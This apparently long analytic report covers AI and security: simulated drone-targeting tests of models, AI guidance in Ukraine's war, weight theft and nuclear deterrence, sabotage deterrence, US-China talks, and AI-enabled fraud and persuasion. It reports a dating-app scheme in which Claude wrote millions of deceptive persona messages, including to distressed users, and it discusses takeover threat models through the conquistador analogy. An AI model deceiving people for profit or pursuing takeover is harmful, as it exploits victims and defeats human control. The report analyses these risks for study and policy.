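In one of the simulated tests described in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), a small drone started 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle that the test had already marked as the target. The AI model had to write code that would make the drone follow the vehicle by camera and hit it without satellite navigation. After each launch, the model received the flight data and could revise its code. Each model had 60 launches in each of nine settings.

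| Model | Hits on a parked, brightly coloured car | Hits on a car at road speed | Hits across all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. When the task was to drop a weight on a slowly moving target, Kimi K3 did much better. Its weight landed within five metres of the target in 53% of flights, compared with 76% for Opus 5. In tests with a jammed or faked satellite signal, K3's drone ended up more than 100 metres off course.

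Anthropic regards these results as a minimum, since the models had no internet access and no human partner to spot their mistakes, but the simulated camera images were simpler than real ones. The tests did not measure uplift. Some real drones use a ready-made module to follow the target, and a group that can buy one gains less from a model that can write the software. The results for open-weight models may already be out of date, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has since replaced K3. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that models had become better at drone and missile software over the previous year, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

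### What AI adds to a drone

The AI inside a drone is usually a small image-recognition program, not a chatbot. In Ukraine, both sides have used large numbers of drones that a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. If the enemy jams the radio link, the pilot loses control, often in the last few hundred metres before the target.

*Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists three things onboard AI can do for a drone. It can work out the drone's position without GPS by comparing the ground below with stored maps. It can pick out vehicles and people in the video. And it can lock on to a target and keep following it after the radio link fails. The ministry says a human operator still makes the final decision to attack. A fully autonomous weapon would also find and choose its own target.

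The word "autonomous" causes some confusion because people also use it for drones that fly a pre-set route to a fixed point. These drones need no pilot, but a person chooses the target before launch.

Since at least mid-2023, Russia and Ukraine have been working on drones that can recognise what they see, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). Trench Art reports that AI guidance spread to Ukraine's short-range attack drones in 2025 and to its mid-range ones in 2026. Rozouvan (2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against Russia in three months. The Hornet is an American-made attack drone with a range of more than 200 km, and most of the strikes used AI guidance.

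*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an earlier study from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed.

It is less clear how close either side is to full autonomy. More than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* agreed that nobody had yet combined navigation, detection, target selection and attack in one reliable weapon. A Ukrainian officer said that in battlefield tests the AI often missed tanks that human pilots could see. Snow or a new coat of paint can also confuse it, and good cameras are expensive for a drone that will fly only once.

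But Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that used autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and hit targets without an operator. Both accounts could be right, since a drone may be able to select targets on its own but do it poorly. Outside observers also have difficulty telling whether a person picked the target in a particular strike. Ground vehicles are at an earlier stage. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) describes a Ukrainian brigade's combat test of a ground robot that navigates by AI.

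### Militias, cartels and terrorists

Armed groups used drones well before this kind of AI was available. Islamic State dropped small bombs from modified hobby drones during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and Mexican cartels have attacked rivals and police in a similar way. People steered these drones, while the Houthis send long-range drones along pre-set routes to fixed targets. There appears to be no well-documented attack in which a cartel or terrorist group used a drone that chose its own target.

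The Russian freelancers may best show how that could change. Ukraine's defence ministry gives its developers access to 5 million labelled battlefield images for training recognition software, which no militia could match. The freelancers used footage they scraped from public sources. Their software would probably be worse, but a group attacking a crowd might not care whether its drone can tell one side's vehicles from the other's. But remotely piloted drones are cheap and already work, so a group whose enemy has no jammers has little reason to switch.

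### Do cheap, precise weapons favour the weak?

The Houthis are the strongest example of how cheap weapons can help a weaker force. ACLED, which collects data on armed conflict, counted more than 520 Houthi attacks in about a year and a half, which targeted at least 176 ships and included 155 strikes on Israeli territory. American-led air campaigns did not fully destroy the group's long-range drones and missiles. According to the Century Foundation, the Houthis also shot down as many as 25 American Reaper drones, together worth more than $750 million, before the two sides agreed to a truce in May 2025. However, the Houthis relied on Iranian designs and imported parts, and there is no sign that AI was important to their success, so their case does not show how much AI adds.

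Some arithmetic shows what AI could add, and how a richer opponent might respond. The average cost of a hit is:

cost per hit = cost of one drone ÷ chance that it hits

The numbers below are invented, except for the assumption that AI makes a hit a little more than three times as likely, which is within the range CSIS gives.

| Invented case | Cost of one drone | Chance of a hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
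| Remotely piloted | $500 | 15% | $3,333 |
| With AI guidance | $700 | 50% | $1,400 |
| Remotely piloted, interceptors stop 80% | $500 | 3% | $16,667 |
| With AI guidance, interceptors stop 80% | $700 | 10% | $7,000 |

AI guidance cuts the cost of each hit by more than half, with or without interceptors. But interceptors multiply that cost by five, so an attacker with AI pays more per hit against a well-defended enemy than an attacker without AI pays against an undefended one. In the last row, the defender faces ten drones for every hit. Firing one interceptor at each drone costs $20,000 if interceptors are $2,000 apiece, and $10 million if they are $1 million apiece. Richer states therefore need cheap interceptors as well as good ones, and they are building them. The company that makes the Hornet also makes a counter-drone system.

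Richer states can also use the same attack drones in much larger numbers. Ukraine is the weaker side in its war, but it has foreign suppliers, huge amounts of battlefield data and more than 200 companies making AI-enabled drones. Russia was slower to develop some of this technology, but its greater resources and centralised production let it expand quickly once something works, according to Euromaidan Press. A militia that depends on smuggled parts cannot fire 10,000 drones in three months. Abo Alasrar thinks the Houthis cannot keep up their earlier rate of attack while other countries keep seizing their supplies, although she expects smugglers to find new routes.

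In a long war between armies, AI guidance probably gives the most help to the side that can build the most drones. A small group that wants to close a shipping lane or frighten a city needs far fewer drones. Armies tend to put their defences around bases, warships and front lines, while a power station or sports stadium may have none. Jamming is one of the simpler ways to protect such places from remotely piloted drones, but it would be much less effective against a drone that had already locked on to its target.

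## Could stolen or misused AI upset the military balance?

Cheap guided drones might let a militia close a shipping lane but would not let it defeat a major power. That would take a decisive military advantage, meaning enough superiority for one side to impose its will without unacceptable losses. Some strategists think advanced AI could give one country such an advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons.

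Theft alone is unlikely to upset the military balance, because the victim still has the original model. The thief can at best match the victim, unless it uses the model sooner, more ruthlessly or on more computers. But a government could also use a stolen model, or misuse one built at home, against countries that have nothing comparable. How much that matters depends on how large an advantage AI can give and how long it lasts.

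### The case for a decisive advantage

In March 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre spoke to a US Senate subcommittee about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of mental tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) describes five risks. AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", or change the sources of national power more gradually. It might help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, or slip out of human control. The race to build it might also start a war, even if the technology turned out less powerful than governments feared.

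Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot launch one in return. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a later talk, adds the example of tools that accurately predict how complicated events will turn out. It also records Mitre's warning that progress on one of the five problems may make another worse. For instance, a secret crash programme might develop a wonder weapon before rivals do but frighten them into attacking first.

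Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two degrees of military superiority in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could disarm its rivals and dictate terms. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

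They expect the advantage to come mainly from speed. Suppose a developer builds an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, then runs 10,000 copies. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, the developer would fit a decade of AI development into a year. The first country to reach superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could then use it to design every other kind of weapon.

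However, faster research does not remove the delays of building and testing, which slowed the rocket builders in Yemen. A wonder weapon made of software could escape most of these delays, but not one that needs thousands of satellites. Mitre himself also says that in the history of military innovation, the advantage has tended to go to whoever adopts a technology well rather than whoever invents it.

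### Four contests in war

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), by Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND, divides the question into four contests: quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralised versus decentralised command, and cyber attack versus cyber defence. A stolen model would help more in some of these contests than in others.

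**Quantity against quality.** AI can replace the pilots who limit how many drones an army can use at once. ScienceBlog describes the report's example, in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller number of better ones. The result comes from a model of combat that dates from the First World War. If every weapon can fire at every enemy, a side's fighting strength is:

strength = effectiveness of each weapon × number of weapons²

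Suppose the opponent has 500 drones, each three times as effective (both numbers are invented). Their strength is 3 × 500², or 750,000, while the strength of the 950 simpler drones is 950², or 902,500. The simpler drones win with about 390 left. The formula overstates their strength if some are out of range or arrive late. A thief who stole the software would also still need to obtain the 950 drones.

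AI can search satellite images much faster than human analysts, which helps the side searching. But the side hiding can use AI to design decoys and work out which false signals will fool the searcher. A stolen model might be particularly useful for this if the victim's military relied on the same model, because the thief could test tricks on it in private until one worked.

AI could support both centralized and dispersed command. A headquarters with AI could read reports from an entire front and send out orders within seconds. If jamming cut off the headquarters, small units with AI on board their drones could keep fighting. An army whose generals distrust their junior officers might choose centralized command even where it works badly.

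**Cyber attack against cyber defence.** Publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of what strategists hoped for. According to Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, the main limit has been a shortage of experts, which AI eases. Stolen weights would matter soonest in cyber conflict, since the attacker needs only computers. It may also reward haste, because the defender may repair a flaw while the attacker waits. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says that surprise matters more in cyber conflict than in other fighting and that countries are likely to use cyber weapons in a first strike.

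### Conquistadors and machine guns

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Spanish conquistadors were to the Aztecs. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo explored that comparison in 2020 in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés started with a few hundred Spaniards and brought down the Aztec empire between 1519 and 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

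Kokotajlo argued that a would-be conqueror does not need more power than everyone else combined. The conquistadors had better weapons, ships and experience of conquest, but their technological lead was modest and they controlled a tiny share of the world's resources. He warned that he was not a historian. After reading several histories, he said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion had not changed.

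Historians put much more weight on disease and local allies. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its population, including the emperor, before the final siege. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war over the Inca succession, which an epidemic had probably set off. The great majority of Cortés's soldiers came from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated Aztec rule. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire* points out that Spanish accounts presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the local people, so they probably understate what those allies did.

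Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso, and that winning over the enemy's subjects was part of the conquistadors' skill. The second reply is more interesting for AI, because a government with very good AI advice might also be better at splitting its enemies' alliances. But the Aztecs had never heard of Spain and had only two years to learn how it fought, whereas the United States and China have studied each other for decades. If one of them stole the other's best model, they would also be fighting with similar tools.

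Colonial machine guns are a purer case of technological superiority. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with Maxim guns, modern rifles and artillery killed more than 10,000 of its opponents and lost about 50 men. Yet two years earlier Ethiopia had defeated an invading Italian army at Adwa, partly because its emperor had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery from Europeans. By 1914 all the great powers had machine guns, which led to trench warfare. Machine guns gave a decisive advantage only over people who could not get them, and theft or open release would give AI to more people.

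### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb, probably sooner than it could have without espionage. The United States did not use this monopoly to impose its will on the Soviet Union. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that summer the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The Americans flew in supplies for almost a year instead of threatening to destroy Soviet cities.

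Some people did want to use the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise. But American leaders doubted that the public would accept an unprovoked attack, and they did not want another war, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice group. The United States also had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and they might not have stopped the Soviet army from occupying western Europe.

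The monopoly therefore shows that a government may hold back from using an enormous advantage, but it is a poor guide to what a more aggressive government would do. A dictator who had stolen a model might not share Truman's reluctance. Winter-Levy gives other examples that do not depend on restraint. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, fought them for years and lost. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, but they still cannot make the North give up what it values most.

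### The comparison with electricity

Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that AI should be compared with electricity rather than the atomic bomb. Electricity is what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that has many uses, keeps improving and requires changes in everything around it. Its military effects came slowly because armies had to train electricians, redesign equipment and reorganise their commands.

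Electric generators entered industry in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing until the 1920s. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it, partly because captains disliked taking orders from land. Radar, perhaps the most important military use of electricity, arrived around the Second World War. Electricity also strengthened armies indirectly by making factories more productive. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were building 30,000 a year.

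Few people foresaw any of this. Journalists and inventors predicted death rays. Richard Gatling, who invented an early rapid-fire gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did more than almost anyone to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

The paper's comparison of Britain and Russia is its most relevant part for judging the effects of theft. Russia's military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and used radio jamming in battle as early as 1904. But Russian industry depended on foreign suppliers for important parts, and the country had too few skilled workers. At Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans listened to unencrypted Russian orders and took about 100,000 prisoners. Russia did much better with submarines, which needed a smaller group of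 specialists, so it was not simply bad at adopting new weapons. A country that stole model weights but had little AI industry might likewise copy a few impressive uses without spreading AI through its armed forces.

OpenAI similarly notes in a paper on international security that general-purpose technology and economic strength have often shaped the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

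Ding and Dafoe suggested that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That date now looks late. They acknowledge that countries may be adopting new technologies faster than they used to, and AI, unlike electricity, can do some of the engineering that adoption requires. The case of Britain and Russia is also only one comparison. Their argument about industry seems stronger than their date, because an army still has to buy equipment, train people and trust the results.

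### Could AI find every nuclear weapon?

Even a country with much better conventional forces has to fear nuclear retaliation. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) explains that each superpower in the Cold War expected that attacking the other would lead to its own destruction. This deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, meaning that enough weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. Lalwani describes three ways to defeat it: destroying all the weapons at once, cutting the communications that would order a launch, or shooting the missiles down.

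Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. But the searcher would need huge numbers of sensors, some in waters the enemy controls, and the enemy could play recordings of submarines to create false targets. The United States tracked Soviet submarines quite well for part of the Cold War, because they were loud and had to pass through narrow straits, but it could never be sure of destroying all of them.

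Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. AI is well suited to spotting these in satellite images, and narrowing the search area would reduce the number of warheads needed to hit them. A country can defend its trucks cheaply by hanging netting over roads, using dummy trucks, and driving at night or under cloud, none of which requires good AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the weapons themselves don't require good AI either, because they rely on technology from the 1940s and 1950s.

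The need to destroy everything sets a very high standard. Suppose a country has 10 missile submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one. The numbers are invented:

| Chance of destroying each target | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.5 | 0.4% |
| 99% | 1.1 | 33% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

According to Winter-Levy, one submarine may carry up to 200 warheads. The table also assumes that failures are independent, but a single trick that fooled the attacker's AI might save dozens of launchers at once. Nobody can rehearse the attack to find out whether that would happen.

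AI's effect on command systems is more uncertain. Some bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and AI does not make them easier to destroy. Hackers with AI might still delay orders or blind early-warning sensors, and the recent discovery of weaknesses in widely used cryptography shows that systems long thought secure may not be. But the American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and an intruder who got into one could not safely test whether the attack would work. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for that situation, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation.

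### What if defence became cheap?

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that the cost of countering nuclear weapons, not physics, has protected them so far. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, an attacker can build more missiles than the defender can afford to stop. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large AI lead could then afford dense networks of radar satellites, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads, and the country's leaders might be more willing to strike if they expected fewer deaths.

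A tenfold saving would not be enough to favour the defender, because it would only bring the interceptor's cost down to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Pimpale's example of an interceptor that does favour the defender costs $100,000, which requires a hundredfold saving. His evidence comes partly from the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. He argues that AI would also make parts cheaper and that military products have more waste to remove, but those two effects would have to provide the rest of the saving. AI would also make the attacker's decoys cheaper.

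Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a disarming strike will probably stay out of reach, but they are less confident of this if AI progresses very rapidly. The outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened countries can adapt. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites but might not notice that an intelligence agency had started using a much better model on data it already collected. A stolen model could create this kind of hidden improvement.

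Fear of a strike can do harm even if no strike is possible. A government that worries its weapons could be destroyed might build more of them, let junior officers launch them or plan to fire at the first warning, each of which makes an accident more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the risks countries will take with AI in nuclear systems depend on their beliefs about technological progress as well as on the progress itself. A false rumour that a rival had stolen a frontier model could therefore be dangerous.

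### Deterrence by sabotage

To stop anyone from gaining a strategic monopoly, Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Because every country knows this, the threat should deter them all from trying. They believe the major powers are already in this situation.

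The sabotage would escalate in steps:

1. Spies watch the rival's developers and data centres.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly steal weights, corrupt training data or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks damage cooling systems or power plants.
4. Missiles or bombs hit the data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

On this ladder, stealing a model's weights is a form of defence. A government that feared a rival's lead could steal the model to cancel that lead, and consider this safer than bombing the building. Although the thief would see the theft as a step towards balance, the victim might see it as preparation for an attack.

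The proposal depends on data centres being hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying one deep underground would take several extra years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They say insiders and hackers could still reach it. To keep the threat from causing a war, they recommend that governments agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site follows the rules.

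Deterrence of this kind needs reliable detection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to sabotage it. This condition rules out weaker countries. A dangerous training run is harder to detect than a nuclear test, which shakes the ground, because from outside it looks much like an ordinary run. Suppose a country watches 100 large foreign data centres, 5 of which house secret projects aimed at dominance. Its spies correctly flag 90% of the secret projects and wrongly flag 10% of the other data centres. Only 4 or 5 of the roughly 14 alarms would be real, so a government that attacked at every alarm would mostly hit data centres with no such project.

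The red line is also hard to place. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, which they distinguish from research in which AI assists people. A developer could move from one to the other gradually, with no single day on which a rival would be justified in attacking. Governments will constantly threaten ordinary companies if the line is set too early. Pimpale points out that if it is set too late, the most capable models will already exist, and destroying the data centre will not destroy copies stored elsewhere.

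Sabotage has a mixed record. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites operations against the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. Sabotage delayed some of these programmes, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and Iran repaired its centrifuges and went on enriching uranium.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds some merit in mutual deterrence because it could slow both sides down, but warns that it could become more dangerous as security improves. Well-protected projects would resist hackers and saboteurs, leaving missile strikes as the only credible threat. The security levels that RAND recommends to protect models from theft would therefore also remove the milder options for deterrence. Deterrence by sabotage also assumes an opponent with known data centres to lose, so it would do little against a terrorist group running a stolen model on rented chips.

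### How long would a stolen lead last?

Suppose a government is 12 months behind the leading developer and steals its newest model. For a moment the two are level. The developer keeps improving, while the thief improves more slowly because it has fewer chips. Measured in months of the developer's progress, the gap is then:

gap = months since the theft × (1 − thief's pace)

The thief's pace is a share of the developer's, so 0.5 means half as fast. These numbers are invented:

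| Thief's pace | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months | Old 12-month gap returns after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no improvement) | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.25 | 4.5 months | 9 months | 16 months |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| 0.8 | 1.2 months | 2.4 months | 60 months |

A thief working at half the developer's pace has two years before it is as far behind as it was before the theft. In that time it could prepare a large cyberattack, but it could hardly design, build and test a new missile defence. A single theft is therefore a poor way to get the weapons that would threaten nuclear deterrence.

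The thief is also weaker than the table implies, because it can run fewer copies. If the developer runs a million copies and the thief has a tenth of the chips, the thief can run about 100,000, each as good as the developer's on the first day. That might still be plenty against a small neighbour with no comparable AI.

A thief that steals the newest model every six months and works at half the developer's pace in between never falls more than three months behind. Spies who stay inside a developer's network for years are therefore a greater threat to the military balance than a single major break-in. A stolen model that is good at AI research would also speed up the thief's work, but it would speed up the developer's work more if the developer has the chips to run many more copies.

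### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries most able to race, steal from each other or sabotage each other's projects, discussed limits on AI in 2026. An earlier round of talks between Presidents Trump and Xi had ended with nothing signed, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump resisted restrictions. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes private talks between the two governments, held while Trump was rejecting such guardrails in public. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set up a line of communication on AI safety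 and to call the technology "super intelligence". Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought the two countries shared a danger but would keep competing.

After a further meeting in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This sounds broader than Xi's November 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

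*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work. Keeping humans "involved" could mean that an officer studies each target, or that someone approves a list of 500 targets in a minute. A drone that locks on to a tank after its pilot loses contact might comply, because a person chose the tank, but a drone that picks its own target within an area chosen by a commander is harder to classify. An inspector could not tell the two drones apart by looking at them, and a software update could quickly turn one into the other.

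The safety channel may be more useful for the dangers discussed here. If a fire destroyed an American data centre, or a Chinese developer found that intruders had accessed its model weights, the affected country's government would have to decide quickly whether the other country was responsible. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. A similar line could help with a false alarm about AI, but only if officials on both sides answered it and believed what they heard.

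## Can AI-run fraud, propaganda and surveillance weaken societies?

A hostile government can damage another country without fighting it, and an unpopular one may care more about controlling its own citizens. Fraud, propaganda and surveillance have always taken a lot of labour, because people had to talk to the victims, write the articles or read the intercepted messages. AI can do most of this work cheaply, but a fraudster still has to collect the money and a propagandist still needs an audience. A government that can already tap its citizens' phones may need little besides the labour that AI can supply.

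### Fraud

Voice-cloning software learns from many recordings how voices differ. Given a short sample of one person's speech, perhaps from social media, it can read out any text in that person's voice. Similar software for video can show the face of a victim's boss making the same movements as a fraudster in front of a camera. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, apparently colleagues, were fakes.

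AI can also carry on the long conversations that much fraud depends on. Anthropic describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised their users as entirely human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to keep buying coins to chat. Claude wrote about 2.36 million of the messages, or nearly 170,000 a day. Matching that would have taken about 175 workers a day, each sending a message every 30 seconds for eight hours.

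The studio hired roughly one person for every three AI personas to make live video calls and follow users on social media, which reassured users who had become suspicious. Each conversation on its own looked like ordinary role-play and did not reveal the payments. When some users confided that they were seriously ill or in distress, the personas carried on as before.

As with phishing, cheap conversation makes more people profitable to target. If one target in 1,000 eventually pays $5,000, the average target is worth $5. A fraudster who spends $20 of labour on each target loses money, but one who spends 50 cents on AI makes an average of $4.50 per target.

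The amount of money people lose this way is hard to estimate. Bengio and colleagues found that there was still little systematic data on how common and severe AI-enabled crime is. Someone who sends money to a caller posing as a grandson often cannot tell whether the voice was cloned or imitated by a person. National fraud totals include both kinds of loss, so a rise in the total does not show how much AI contributed. Even Anthropic, which could count the dating apps' messages, gives no figure for users' losses.

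A fraudster with a convincing AI voice still needs an account to receive the money, and the victim's bank or employer may check before paying. Fraud can ruin families and make people afraid to answer the phone, but its direct effect on a country is more like a recurring financial loss than a political crisis.

### How persuasive is a chatbot?

Propaganda is harder to assess, because people can read it without believing it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with one of the models, which argued for a set position, and then rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

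The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by about 12 points. The average across everything the researchers tested was 9.4. These figures are average movements along a scale, not the share of people who changed sides, since someone who moves from 20 to 32 still disagrees.

Among models the researchers tuned in the same way, each tenfold rise in training compute increased persuasiveness by about 1.8 points. Post-training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

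A small open-weight model became as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o when a second program picked the best of at least 12 draft replies. That second program was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained on more than 56,000 conversations, so fewer people could afford this method than the small model's size suggests.

Newer AI models can be more persuasive than skilled people. In experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 almost instantly. When the researchers made a model write as slowly and briefly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had practised against AI.

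The persuasive effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later experiments, a 12.9-point effect had shrunk to 1.9 points after five to ten months, although the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by an average of 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised, so AI might be more useful for mobilising supporters than for converting opponents. However, signing a petition takes much less effort than going out to vote.

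### From a conversation to a vote

The participants in these experiments were paid to take part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to find people who had not already signed up for a study. They advertised on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 wrote at least two messages. In a separate experiment, a chatbot conversation raised support for an immigration policy by about five percentage points a month later. The table applies both results to a million voters, and the last step is invented:

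| Step | People |
|---|---|
| See the advert | 1,000,000 |
| Have a conversation (0.88%) | 8,845 |
| Support the policy a month later because of it (5%) | 442 |
| Change their vote because of it (invented: 1 in 10) | 44 |

If these million voters split 50.5% to 49.5%, changing the result would require at least 5,001 of them to switch sides. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would only raise the number who switch from 44 to 88.

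Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign adverts. But they assume that the chatbot works as well in real life as in the experiment, and that an advert keeps only 1% of its experimental effect, which was the lowest guess among 12 experts. At the experts' median guess of 14%, an advert would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than the chatbot.

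Reaching more people can make up for weak persuasion. Ordinary text messages raised turnout in the 2018 US midterm elections by 0.25 percentage points, or 2,500 extra voters per million, according to Northeastern University's *political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*. Campaigns now use bots that imitate candidates and text with thousands of voters at once, as Javaid (2026) describes in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Companies that run popular chatbots can reach people even more easily, since hundreds of millions already talk to their models every week.

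### Campaigns without an audience

Most of the influence operations Anthropic found had few real readers. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. It also had more than 300 fake accounts to spread the articles, but hardly anyone else noticed them. In Kenya, one person produced political posts in batches of 50, but they never spread beyond fake accounts and local influencers.

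AI makes articles easier to produce, but it does not give people more time to read them. New accounts start without followers, and social media platforms tend to promote posts that already get a reaction. Fake accounts can react to each other's posts, but this creates patterns that platforms look for. Campaigns run by people also struggled to reach a wide audience. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Anthropic's cases may make AI campaigns look weaker than they are, though, because the company stopped several before they could build an audience.

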